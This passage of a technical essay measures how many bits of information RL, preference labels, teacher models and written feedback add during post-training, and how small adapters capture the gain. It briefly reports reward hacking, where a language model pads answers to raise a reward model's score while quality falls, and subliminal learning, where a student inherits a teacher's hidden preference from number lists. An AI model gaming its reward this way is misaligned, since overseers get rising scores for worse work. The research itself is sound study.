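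Long rollouts make RL noisy too. A 10,000-token rollout might contain a thousand choices as irrelevant as the greeting, and the same advantage multiplies the gradient of every one. With 512 rollouts, each choice gets a typical push of about 6, and a thousand independent pushes combine to a length of about 180, more than the 128 for the conversion. The useful push would still be much larger than any single irrelevant one, but most of the update would be noise. The essay acknowledges that policy gradients have high variance, but doesn't settle whether this is better or worse than the noise from pretraining's other objectives.

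It follows from the mathematics that irrelevant features cancel if they are independent of the reward, but it is still a conjecture that this explains RL's speed in large models. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues call their version a hypothesis. Their finding that RL needs fewer trained parameters than SFT is consistent with it, but they did not measure signal and noise in the gradients. A more direct test would compare RL with SFT on successful rollouts, giving both methods the same number of fresh rollouts at every step, and check whether the gap between them grows with the pass rate.

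## Feedback with more detail: preference models, step scores, teachers and written comments

When each rollout gets only a pass or a fail, RL has to average over many attempts to find the useful choices. More detailed feedback can identify them directly, but the extra information has to come from outside the rollout, whether from a person, another model, a test program or an existing text.

| Feedback | What it covers | Who or what supplies it | Most information it can add |
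|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Two complete answers | A person or a judging model | 1 bit per pair |
| Reward model's score | One complete answer | A model trained on preferences | Several bits about the reward model, but none about people beyond what its training supplied |
| Step score | One step of a rollout | A person, a judging model or extra rollouts | 1 bit per step, for a right-or-wrong mark |
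| Value function | Every point in a rollout | A model trained on earlier verdicts | Nothing beyond those verdicts and its own pretraining |
| Teacher's probabilities | Every token of a rollout | Another model | An amount that grows with the number of tokens |
| Written feedback | A whole rollout or part of it | A test program, a person or a judging model | The surprisal of the comment |
| Information-gain reward | One stretch of reasoning | The next token of an existing text | The surprisal of that token |

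### Comparisons between two answers

An annotator who compares two answers can give only two results, so the comparison provides at most 1 bit. It provides less if the reward model can already predict the choice. For example, if the reward model scores one answer 2 points higher, and that answer therefore has an 88% chance of winning, the comparison provides 0.53 bits on average.

Annotators also disagree. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better and a project reports 73% agreement. How much information a label carries then depends on what the 73% measures.

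If it means that an annotator picks the better answer 73% of the time, each label provides 1 − H(0.73), or 0.16 bits, about which answer is better. If it means that two annotators choose the same answer 73% of the time, each must be more accurate than that, because they can agree only when both are right or both are wrong. For two equally accurate annotators who make independent mistakes, the accuracy a satisfies

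a² + (1−a)² = 0.73,

which gives a = 0.84. Each label then provides 1 − H(0.84), or about 0.36 bits.

Both calculations treat disagreement as error. If people want different things, there may be no better answer, and the target would have to be something like the share of people who prefer each answer.

DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs, which could provide at most 66,000 bits, or about 8 kilobytes. At 0.16 bits per pair, they would provide 1.3 kilobytes. DeepSeek's V3 model made the comparisons, so they reflect V3's judgement, and reflect human wishes only to the extent that V3 had already learned them.

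Comparisons can also overlap. If A beats B and B beats C, a consistent annotator will prefer A to C, so asking about A and C adds no information. Comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 comparisons, but a complete ranking of 100 answers contains only 525 bits, or 0.11 bits per comparison. Identifying the best answer takes 6.6 bits.

### Over-optimising a reward model

A reward model can score any number of rollouts. Each score can take many values, so it may provide several bits of information about the reward model itself. But by the data-processing inequality, the scores cannot contain more information about human wishes than the reward model got from its pretraining and the comparisons it was trained on.

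If the preferred answers in the comparisons were usually longer, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. At first this helps, because longer answers tend to be more complete. Later the language model starts padding its answers, and the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. More rollouts will not correct the error, because the same reward model scores all of them. This problem is called over-optimisation, and it is a form of the reward hacking that led DeepSeek to limit its use of preference-based rewards.

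Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. They used this model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels, and then optimised a language model against each proxy. The large reward model's score, which they called the gold reward, rose and then fell while the proxy's score kept improving.

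If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, their results fit these curves:

- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- RL: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold reward, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces that gain. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With RL, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it held for n up to 60,000.

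Their experiments also suggest that the comparisons limit what a reward model can learn. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy reward models were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not change the gold reward, but training once on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

Random error in the proxy cannot fully explain the decline. If the proxy's score equaled the gold reward plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves with the same variance, answers that the proxy scored 4 points above the mean would, on average, be 2 points above the mean in gold reward. Selecting harder would then raise the gold reward by less than the proxy's score, but would not lower it. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or something other than noise is involved, possibly errors like the reward for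 length.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods such as DPO follow the same curve as RL when GPT-4 judges quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation.

A later result describes how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the quality of each possible answer as a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the data give no reason to think that any other answer is better or worse than average. The most a model can do is choose the best relevant answer among those 2M. This leads to the limit

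gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt and K is the KL divergence from the starting model, in nats. If K is small, the model has not moved far enough to use all the data. If K is much larger than the logarithm, further movement risks over-optimisation.

The logarithm makes extra comparisons much less valuable. If p is one half, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 40%, and doubling the limit from its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons. More comparisons may keep adding bits, as they would in ranking 100 answers, but choosing the best of m answers takes only log2 m bits.

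To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion weights to label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion weights. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward. Log M itself explained 99.0%, so that test barely distinguishes the two, although the square root of log M fitted better for the larger proxies. Formulas in which gains grow in proportion to M or to the square root of M fitted far worse. The trend also held when noise flipped a third of the labels. The experiments only selected and reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and used no human labels or RL.

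### Scores for individual steps

A step score judges part of a rollout. If an annotator marks each of 20 steps as right or wrong, the marks can provide up to 20 bits. If she marks only the first mistake, there are 21 possible results, including no mistake, so the limit is 4.4 bits. That is still more than four times what a verdict on the final answer can provide, and the mark shows where the reasoning failed.

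A value function places credit without anyone marking the steps. It is a model that estimates, from any point in a rollout, the chance that the rollout will eventually pass. The training program credits each step with the change in that chance. In the train problem, where the model passes a quarter of the time, the estimates might be as follows:

| Step | Chance of a pass afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
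| "Great question!" | 0.25 | 0 |
| Convert 30 minutes to half an hour | 0.90 | +0.65 |
| Divide 45 by 0.5 | 0.98 | +0.08 |
| Write the answer, 90 | 1.00 | +0.02 |

The credits add up to +0.75, the same advantage an outcome reward gives every token in the rollout. The value function assigns most of this total to the conversion and none to the greeting. This can greatly reduce noise, but it adds no new information about the task if the value function was trained only on earlier verdicts.

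Developers can also estimate these chances by generating several continuations from each step and counting the passes. The extra verdicts supply new information, but scoring one 20-step rollout with 16 continuations per step requires generating 320 continuations. Even then, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, which would make the effect of most minor steps too small to detect.

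DeepSeek listed step scores among its unsuccessful attempts for R1 and gave three reasons. First, reasoning often does not divide neatly into steps. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. Third, a learned step scorer makes reward hacking likely, and retraining it to prevent this takes more resources. GRPO, the RL method DeepSeek used, also has no value function.

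Several methods from 2025 and 2026 score each token using the probabilities that a language model assigns to it, so they don't need to divide rollouts into steps.

### A teacher that scores every token

Ordinary distillation is SFT on a teacher's answers. The student trains on the teacher's reasoning, which may never include examples of how to recover from mistakes that only the student makes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the rollout and the teacher scores it.

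Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, gives each token the advantage

log π_teacher(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)) − log π_student(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)).

The advantage is positive if the teacher was more likely than the student to write that token, and negative if it was less likely. In the earlier example, the teacher converts minutes to hours 90% of the time and the student 10% of the time, so the student gets −3.17 bits for dividing immediately and +3.17 bits for converting first. Averaged over the student's own choices, the penalty is 2.54 bits, which is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. The teacher can calculate all these scores in a single pass through the finished text, and it can also score a partial rollout.

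In one of the lab's examples, the student has to work out how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan. The correct answer is zero, because they melt, but the student treats the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher gives the largest penalties to tokens that begin the misguided parts of the reasoning. It barely penalises the wrong final answer, because that follows from what the student had already written.

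Thinking Machines Lab describes the information from a teacher as O(N) bits per rollout of N tokens, compared with O(1) for RL. O(N) describes how the information can grow with the length of the rollout, but the teacher supplies little at tokens where it already agrees with the student. If the two models differed by 2.54 bits at each of 200 tokens in a 10,000-token rollout and agreed everywhere else, the divergence would total about 500 bits.

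To test how efficient this feedback is, the lab trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 base model with RL for 70 updates, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The student reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 updates. Distillation also worked with shorter rollouts and smaller batches, and the lab estimates that it took 50 to 100 times less compute overall than RL.

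That figure leaves out the RL run that produced the teacher. Including it, making one student by this route costs slightly more than RL alone. If ten students learned from the same teacher, the saving would be about eight- or ninefold. The lab's other comparisons also depend on a teacher that someone has already trained:

| Comparison | Reported saving | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation against the RL run that made the teacher | 50 to 100 times less compute | The RL run itself |
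| Distillation against more SFT on a teacher's answers, to raise an AIME score from 60% to 70% | 9 to 30 times less compute | Training the teacher; the lab also extrapolated the SFT result |
| The Qwen team's figures: 1,800 GPU-hours for distillation, 17,920 for RL | About 10 times fewer GPU-hours | Training the teacher |

In the second comparison, the saving is ninefold if the teacher's answers already exist and thirtyfold if someone has to generate them.

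In the first experiment, everything the teacher had learned beyond the base model came from the verdicts from 70 RL updates, so distillation could not supply more information about the task than those verdicts contained. The extra bits gave a far more detailed description of the behaviour that RL had already found, so the student no longer had to search for it.

This detail lets a student learn a lot from a single prompt. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a student on 5,120 rollouts for one calculus problem, the student roughly matched its teacher's AIME score, whereas RL on a single problem often just teaches a model to memorize the answer. However, a student can learn only from tokens it writes. If it never produces a fact or method, the teacher can't reward it, so the lab first used SFT to bring the student closer to the teacher.

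Detailed scores can also be unreliable. A paper summarised in *On Policy Distillation* (2026) found the token-by-token estimate brittle on long tasks. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, say it is still unclear when the signal helps and when it does harm. Thinking Machines Lab calls the reward "unhackable" because a low divergence always means the teacher would approve of the student's behaviour, but this doesn't protect against the teacher's own errors.

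### Traits that come with the teacher

A teacher's probabilities reflect all its habits, not just its skill at the task. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports an experiment in which on-policy distillation, without any reward for the task, passed on a teacher's habit of reasoning more briefly, and the student performed as well as before. The developers wanted that habit, but distillation can also pass on unintended ones.

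Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with an effect they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tuned a student on these lists, which did not mention cats, and the student sometimes acquired the obsession too. When asked for its favourite animal, it might answer, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

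The lists had more than enough capacity to carry such a preference. Picking one favourite from a thousand animals takes about 10 bits, and a single random three-digit number has a surprisal of almost 10 bits. If the instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses, SFT will push the student towards those choices. This can alter other behaviour, because the same weights produce both the numbers and the answers about animals. A checker that only tested whether the student's own lists had the right format would provide at most 1 bit per list, and no information about cats.

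Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a smaller Qwen model. Other researchers reproduced it in a Gemma model. Researchers still disagree about how general it is. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added numbers instead of the model's original weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check this explanation for the GPT models.

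### Written feedback

A program that fails a test often produces an error message. The message might report a division by zero on line 73 and include the input that caused it. If the model had assigned equal probability to every combination of ten error types and 100 lines, the type and line number alone would provide about 10 bits. GRPO uses only the pass-or-fail result.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, turn such messages into token scores without a stronger teacher. The model first writes an attempt, and the environment returns feedback f. The same model then rereads the attempt with the feedback in its prompt and calculates how probable each token now seems. The advantage of a token is

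log π(y_t | x, f, y_1 … y_(t−1)) − log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)).

In one example, a model has to write a function that returns the numbers up to n. Its code includes n, and the feedback is that it shouldn't. When the model rereads the code with this feedback, it gives a lower probability to the part that sets the end of the range, and about the same probability to most other tokens. The feedback doesn't identify which token to change, so the model works that out using what it has already learned about programming.

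Hübotter and colleagues tested the method, called SDPO, on 131 recent programming problems using a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights. SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while an improved version of GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO also matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many rollouts.

SDPO's gain over GRPO came partly from the content of the feedback and partly from placing credit on individual tokens. SDPO still beat GRPO when its token scores were averaged into one score for the whole rollout, so that it placed credit no more precisely than GRPO. Separate scores for each position did better, and scores for the 100 most likely tokens at each position did better still.

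They also tried SDPO on science questions and tool use, where the environment returned only a score. A successful rollout served as feedback on failed attempts at the same question. SDPO averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. On chemistry, an Olmo 3 model reached 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO, although GRPO did better on biology. The checker's scores were the only outside information in these tests, so SDPO apparently made better use of them. This isn't certain, because each method got the same training time, not the same number of scores.

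Written feedback can be especially useful before a model first solves a problem, because an error message can rule out a mistake straight away. On programming problems that the starting model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same chance of finding a solution.

SDPO depends on the model's ability to understand its own mistakes. It helped the smallest Qwen3 models only slightly, and a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. The teacher must also change slowly. When Hübotter and colleagues used the latest version of the student as its own teacher, without limiting how fast the teacher changed, training eventually diverged.

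### Rewards for reasoning during pretraining

Ordinary text can also supply detailed rewards. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, have the model write some reasoning before it predicts the next token of a document. The reward is the increase in the log-probability of the actual token:

r = log p(x_t | context, reasoning) − log p̄(x_t | context).

The second probability comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. Suppose this copy gives "grey" a 15% chance after "The sky is". If the model first reasons that an earlier sentence mentioned rain and then gives "grey" a 60% chance, the reward is log2(0.60/0.15), or 2 bits. The reward is negative if the reasoning makes the token less likely. The update changes how likely the model is to produce that reasoning, but does not train the model directly on the word "grey".

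This reward needs no answer key, because the document already contains the next token. It is also larger when the reasoning is more useful, whereas Reinforcement Pre-Training, described earlier, rewards only a correct prediction. With the same data and compute, RLP averaged 43.4% on mathematics and science tests, compared with 41.7% for Reinforcement Pre-Training.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared RLP with more ordinary pretraining, starting from a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion weights:

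| Further training | Text used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.2% |
| Ordinary pretraining, same amount of text | 170 million tokens | 35.0% |
| Ordinary pretraining, same compute | 6 billion tokens | 38.0% |
| RLP | 170 million tokens | 43.4% |

At 3 bits per token, the 6 billion tokens would provide 18 billion bits, while RLP's text would provide about half a billion. RLP still improved on the starting model by more than twice as much. The number of bits in the text predicted the improvement poorly because the tests rewarded reasoning, and RLP used its compute to train reasoning.

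It is less clear how much of this advantage lasts. In another experiment with a billion tokens of general text, RLP led ordinary pretraining by 5.2 percentage points. After both models went through the same SFT and RL, the lead halved to 2.6 points, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that the gains compound with post-training.

### From RL towards maximum likelihood

Developers can also change how RL uses its verdicts without asking for more detailed feedback. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* connects the objective of supervised learning, log p, with that of RL, p, through the series

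log p = −[(1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + (1−p)³/3 + …].

The power (1−p)^k is the chance that k rollouts all fail. Keeping only the first term gives the ordinary RL objective, apart from a constant, while keeping all of them gives maximum likelihood, the objective of pretraining and SFT. The paper's method, MaxRL, keeps as many terms as there are rollouts for each prompt.

MaxRL requires only a small change to the REINFORCE training program. REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the successful rollouts and divides by the number of all rollouts, while MaxRL divides by the number of successes. Without a baseline, the MaxRL estimate is the SFT gradient on the successful rollouts for that prompt. More rollouts make the REINFORCE estimate less noisy, but in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to maximum likelihood. *RL2ML* (2026) develops further objectives between RL and maximum likelihood for which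 the estimate also matches the objective exactly.

The objectives differ in how much weight they give to tasks of different difficulty:

| Pass rate | RL | GRPO | MaxRL with 16 terms | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 15 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The GRPO column is for the original version, which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives extra weight to very easy tasks as well as hard ones.

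In the earlier toy model, RL was slow at low pass rates because p grew at a rate proportional to p². The maximum-likelihood weight of 1/p removes one factor of p, so p grows exponentially, as in supervised learning. An experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, found a similar difference. One classifier learned from the correct labels, while others guessed and learned only whether each guess was right. With enough guesses per image, MaxRL closely matched training on the labels. REINFORCE made little progress from its low initial pass rate, even with a very large number of guesses.

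MaxRL also matched or beat GRPO on all four mathematics tests when training language models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. The models trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. When a perfect checker selected from repeated attempts, the GRPO models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as the MaxRL models to get the same results.

The method currently works only with pass/fail rewards, and it does not increase the information in a verdict.

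## How little post-training has to write into the weights

The number of verdicts in an RL run limits how much the model can learn from it. The finished model gives a second limit, which requires no knowledge of the training. Suppose two people both have the base model, and one wants to send the other the tuned model. If a 1,000-bit file is enough to turn the base model into the tuned one, training needed to add no more than 1,000 bits, because files of that length can distinguish at most 2^1,000 models.

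The sender and receiver must agree on how to read the file before tuning starts. Otherwise the program that reads it could already contain the tuned weights, and a one-bit file would be enough. The small file usually reproduces the tuned model's test score, not the model itself. A fully trained model may also have learned many other things, so the file's size is an upper limit only on the information needed to improve the score.

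### Adapters of rank 1

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the model's weights frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix:

W' = W + γBA.

Here W is the original matrix, γ is a constant, and training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so together they have 8,192 numbers. That count grows in proportion to the rank.

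Thinking Machines compared adapters of ranks 1 to 512 with full training, trying a range of learning rates for each. In SFT on two large public datasets, high-rank adapters learned as fast as full training. Lower-rank adapters did too at first, but learned more slowly after a point that depended on their rank. The lab attributes the slowdown to the adapters running out of capacity.

In RL, rank made no visible difference. The lab trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school problems from GSM8K and harder ones from MATH. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within the noise of RL. A larger experiment used a Qwen3 base model with 8 billion weights and DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 problems. The model progressed almost identically at every rank, including on AIME problems it had not trained on. Models trained either way learned to backtrack and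 check their own work.

Schulman and his colleagues had expected this from counting bits. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so the verdicts could provide at most

10,000 × 32 = 320,000 bits.

A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million numbers. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity for facts of 2 bits per number. At that rate, the adapter could hold about 6 million bits, 19 times as much as the verdicts could provide. The lab also predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce R1-Zero's training, which used 5.3 million verdicts.

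SFT can fill the same adapter quickly. The lab puts the loss on typical training text at about 1 bit per token, so 6 million bits would be enough to memorize about 6 million tokens. DeepSeek-R1's SFT examples contain 700 times as many tokens. This comparison overstates the capacity SFT needs, as the lab points out, because a model needs less capacity to learn what helps on new text than to memorize a dataset perfectly.

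The RL result fits the estimate of one bit per rollout but tests it only weakly. The rank-1 adapters' 3 million parameters take up 48 million bits at 16 bits each, 150 times as many as the verdicts on the rollouts could provide. The adapters might therefore have matched full training even if RL had needed ten times as many bits as the estimate allows.

A small adapter can also underperform for reasons other than its size. Adapters on the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, did worse than adapters on the other main layers, even with slightly more trained parameters (0.25 billion against 0.24 billion). In some SFT experiments, large batches hurt adapters more than they hurt full training, and raising the rank did not help.

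### Thirteen numbers

Ordinary LoRA can't go below rank 1, which for an 8-billion-weight model still means millions of numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues designed TinyLoRA to go much lower. It first breaks each weight matrix W into components by a standard procedure, singular value decomposition, and keeps only the strongest few (two in the main experiments). These components give three fixed matrices, U, Σ and V. The update is

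W' = W + UΣ(v_1 P_1 + … + v_u P_u)V^T,

where the P matrices are random and fixed, and training changes only the numbers v_1 to v_u. Different weight matrices can share the same v's. If they all do, the whole model has only u trained numbers, and u can be as low as 1.

The experiment described earlier, in which RL raised a Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91% and SFT raised it to 83%, trained 13 such numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. The model went through the 7,500 training problems three times, with four rollouts per problem each time, which produced 90,000 verdicts. Those verdicts could have carried up to 90,000 bits, but the 15-point improvement required at most 208. Training even a single number raised accuracy by about 4 points.

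SFT needed adapters of at least a million numbers to work well. RL found a setting of just 13 numbers that scores 91%, so 13 numbers (26 bytes) are enough for the skill. SFT could have chosen the same setting, but it chose a worse one because its loss measures how well the model predicts the example answers, including their wording.

The team also trained on 8,523 problems from the hardest level of a larger mathematics collection, and tested the model on six sets of problems:

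| Numbers trained | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of all six tests | Share of full training's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 3.3% | 30.0% | 40.3% | – |
| 13 | 74.6% | 16.0% | 54.5% | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 76.6% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 53.2% | 87% |
| All 7.6 billion weights | 78.2% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 55.2% | 100% |

Other models needed more trained numbers. A 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model got 29% of the gain with 16 numbers and 80% with 252. A mathematics-specialised version of the 7-billion-weight model got 29% of the gain with 196 numbers. Across the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to come within 5% of their best performance.

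### What the thirteen numbers depend on

The 15-point gain on GSM8K depends on the model's starting score, for which the paper gives two different figures. In the table of harder tests, which also includes GSM8K, the model scores 88.2% before training and 91.8% with 13 trained numbers, a gain of only 3.6 points. The starting scores for the 3-billion-weight model differ too. In one experiment it reached 70% after improving by a little over 10 points, so it must have started near 60%, but the table gives 76.0% before training.

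The table takes its untrained scores from another team's paper, so differences in prompts or scoring could explain the gap. If so, some of the 15 points may have come from learning to present answers in the form the checker expected, since the reward required an exact match and a model can miss that by writing the right number in the wrong place. The results on the harder tests are less open to this doubt, because 13 numbers added 10 points to MATH500 even from the higher starting scores, though those starting scores also come from the other paper.

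Qwen may also have had an advantage from pretraining. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues cite evidence that Qwen models had seen problems like these, and they found that Llama 3 models needed about ten times as many trained numbers to perform equally well. Llama barely improved with fewer than five numbers, but it reached 85% on GSM8K with 500, which fill a kilobyte. Thinking Machines chose Llama for its main RL experiments because the Qwen developers had deliberately included data that improves mathematical ability.

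The fixed matrices U, Σ and V come from the model's own weights, so a receiver who has the base model can calculate them, and the sender needn't include them in the file. The limit of 208 bits therefore holds, but only for a receiver who already has those particular weights. The 13 numbers adjust how strongly the model uses some of the main patterns that earlier training put in the weights. In a model with random weights, the same 26 bytes would achieve nothing. The starting model had also been through instruction tuning, so the 208 bits do not include what that stage added.

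The team suggests that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that RL changed only its style, perhaps by making its answers longer. They tested only mathematics and warn that the result may not carry over to fields such as science or creative writing.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that post-training mostly brings out what a model already knows predates these experiments. In *LIMA*, a 2023 study of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. They argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format and style to use with people.

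Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis objected that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial". Raghavendra and colleagues, and separately Lambert, took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should be enough for a model to reach its best performance, and found that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more. Chen and colleagues counted knowledge as superficial only if training the model's last layer could bring it out, and found that reasoning did not meet that standard.

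Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced these terms with a length in bits. They define the complexity of a task T at a score δ as the length of the shortest program that achieves at least that score:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

If the program can also use a model's weights θ without counting them toward its length, its minimum length is C(T_δ | θ). The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model, but only a short one with it. "Short" has no natural cut-off, so the team measured how the score rises with program length.

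No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so every measured length is an upper limit. The team built programs in three ways:

- *Prompts.* The program contains a compressed prompt with instructions or a few worked examples, and the weights stay fixed.
- *Training data.* The program contains compressed examples, and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs. The model itself does the compression, in the same way as the sender and receiver who trained identical models on a text.
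- *Adapters.* The program contains the trained numbers of a LoRA adapter.

They counted the Python script as part of the program, but not the standard software libraries it uses.

Very short programs raised scores substantially. On GSM8K, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Most of those bits were code, since the script takes 3,704 bits for the prompt method and 2,832 for the training-data method. That leaves 654 to 1,526 bits, depending on the method, for all the information the program added about grade-school mathematics. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference.

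The last few points of accuracy took far more information. Olmo 3 32B needed 151 kilobytes to reach 78.4% on GSM8K, about 280 times as much as it needed to reach 72.2%, and much larger programs raised accuracy hardly any further. This supports the critics' observation that a few examples don't give a model everything it can gain, even though most of the improvement takes less than a kilobyte.

### Before and after post-training

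The team also compared models at different stages of training. With a randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B, no program scored above 1.1% on GSM8K. With the pretrained model, the best score was 67.6%, using a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes). On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys rules such as "use only lowercase", the best score was 26.6% with the randomly initialised model and 68.5% with the pretrained one, using a program of 25 million bits.

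Post-training raised the best scores further. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the best GSM8K score went from 58.4% to 82.8%. High scores also took much shorter programs after post-training, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought hardly any further improvement. For Olmo 3 7B, that is 500 times shorter than the program the pretrained model needed on GSM8K, and 2,500 times shorter than the one it needed on IFEval.

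This fall is partly due to the post-training data, which, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues note, included the GSM8K and IFEval training sets for both models. A pretrained model needs a program that contains examples of the task, but a post-trained model has already seen those examples, so its weights already hold the information they would provide. The team also tested translation and another language task to check for this effect.

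The largest figure in the comparison, 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes), is probably far too high. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of this length. That is about the size of all its weights at 16 bits each, so the program was apparently a complete copy of a fine-tuned model. The examples used to fine-tune it compress to about 30 million bits. A program that contained those examples and repeated the training exactly should produce the same model and be less than a thousandth as long.

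The short programs also cover only one task each. Half a kilobyte may be enough for grade-school mathematics, and another half a kilobyte for French, but post-training has to prepare a model for thousands of uses. SmolLM3's post-training data contained 37.5 billion tokens, not counting repeats. The experiments do not show how long a program would have to be to reproduce everything the model learned from that data.

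### Small files and guarantees on new problems

A small file can also help show that a model has learned something general rather than memorized the answers to its training problems. A file of a few thousand bits has little room for the answers to hundreds of thousands of problems, so a high score on them is unlikely to be due to memorization or luck.

Statisticians call a guarantee vacuous if it is too weak to be useful, such as a proof that accuracy is at least −20%. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first useful guarantees for pretrained language models. Its method required compressing the whole model, and *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) points out that the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text. The later paper extended the method to models with up to 70 billion weights by treating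 tokens instead of documents as data points.

After RL, only the change from the base model needs compressing. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a guarantee for this case. With probability at least 1 − δ, accuracy on new problems of the same kind is no lower than the measured accuracy minus

√(ln(3/δ)/(2m₀)) + (1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ))/(2m)).

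C is the length of the file in bits and m is the number of training problems. The team measured accuracy on m₀ = 4,096 of those problems, with n = 64 rollouts each, and set δ to 0.05. The first term accounts for testing on only a sample of the problems, and the second grows with the length of the file. Even with 2.5 million training problems, the most in any of the team's experiments, a rank-1 adapter of 3 million numbers at 2 bits each would make the second term larger than 1, which would mean subtracting more than 100 percentage points. A useful guarantee therefore needs a much smaller file.

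Zhu and colleagues started with a Qwen3.5 model that has 4 billion weights. They put 16 trained numbers at each of 249 places in the model, for a total of 3,984, and rounded every number to one of five values. A compression code then stored each choice in 0.8 to 2 bits on average. The file also had to include the five values themselves (80 bits) and 4 bits for the choice of how many values to use. The last column below applies the formula to the published figures:

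| Domain | Training problems | File length | Amount to subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

All four files are smaller than a kilobyte. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy. Some of that improvement may again come from learning the required format. The base model scored only about 4% on database queries, where the rules required the answer to appear between particular markers.

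### The need for distillation

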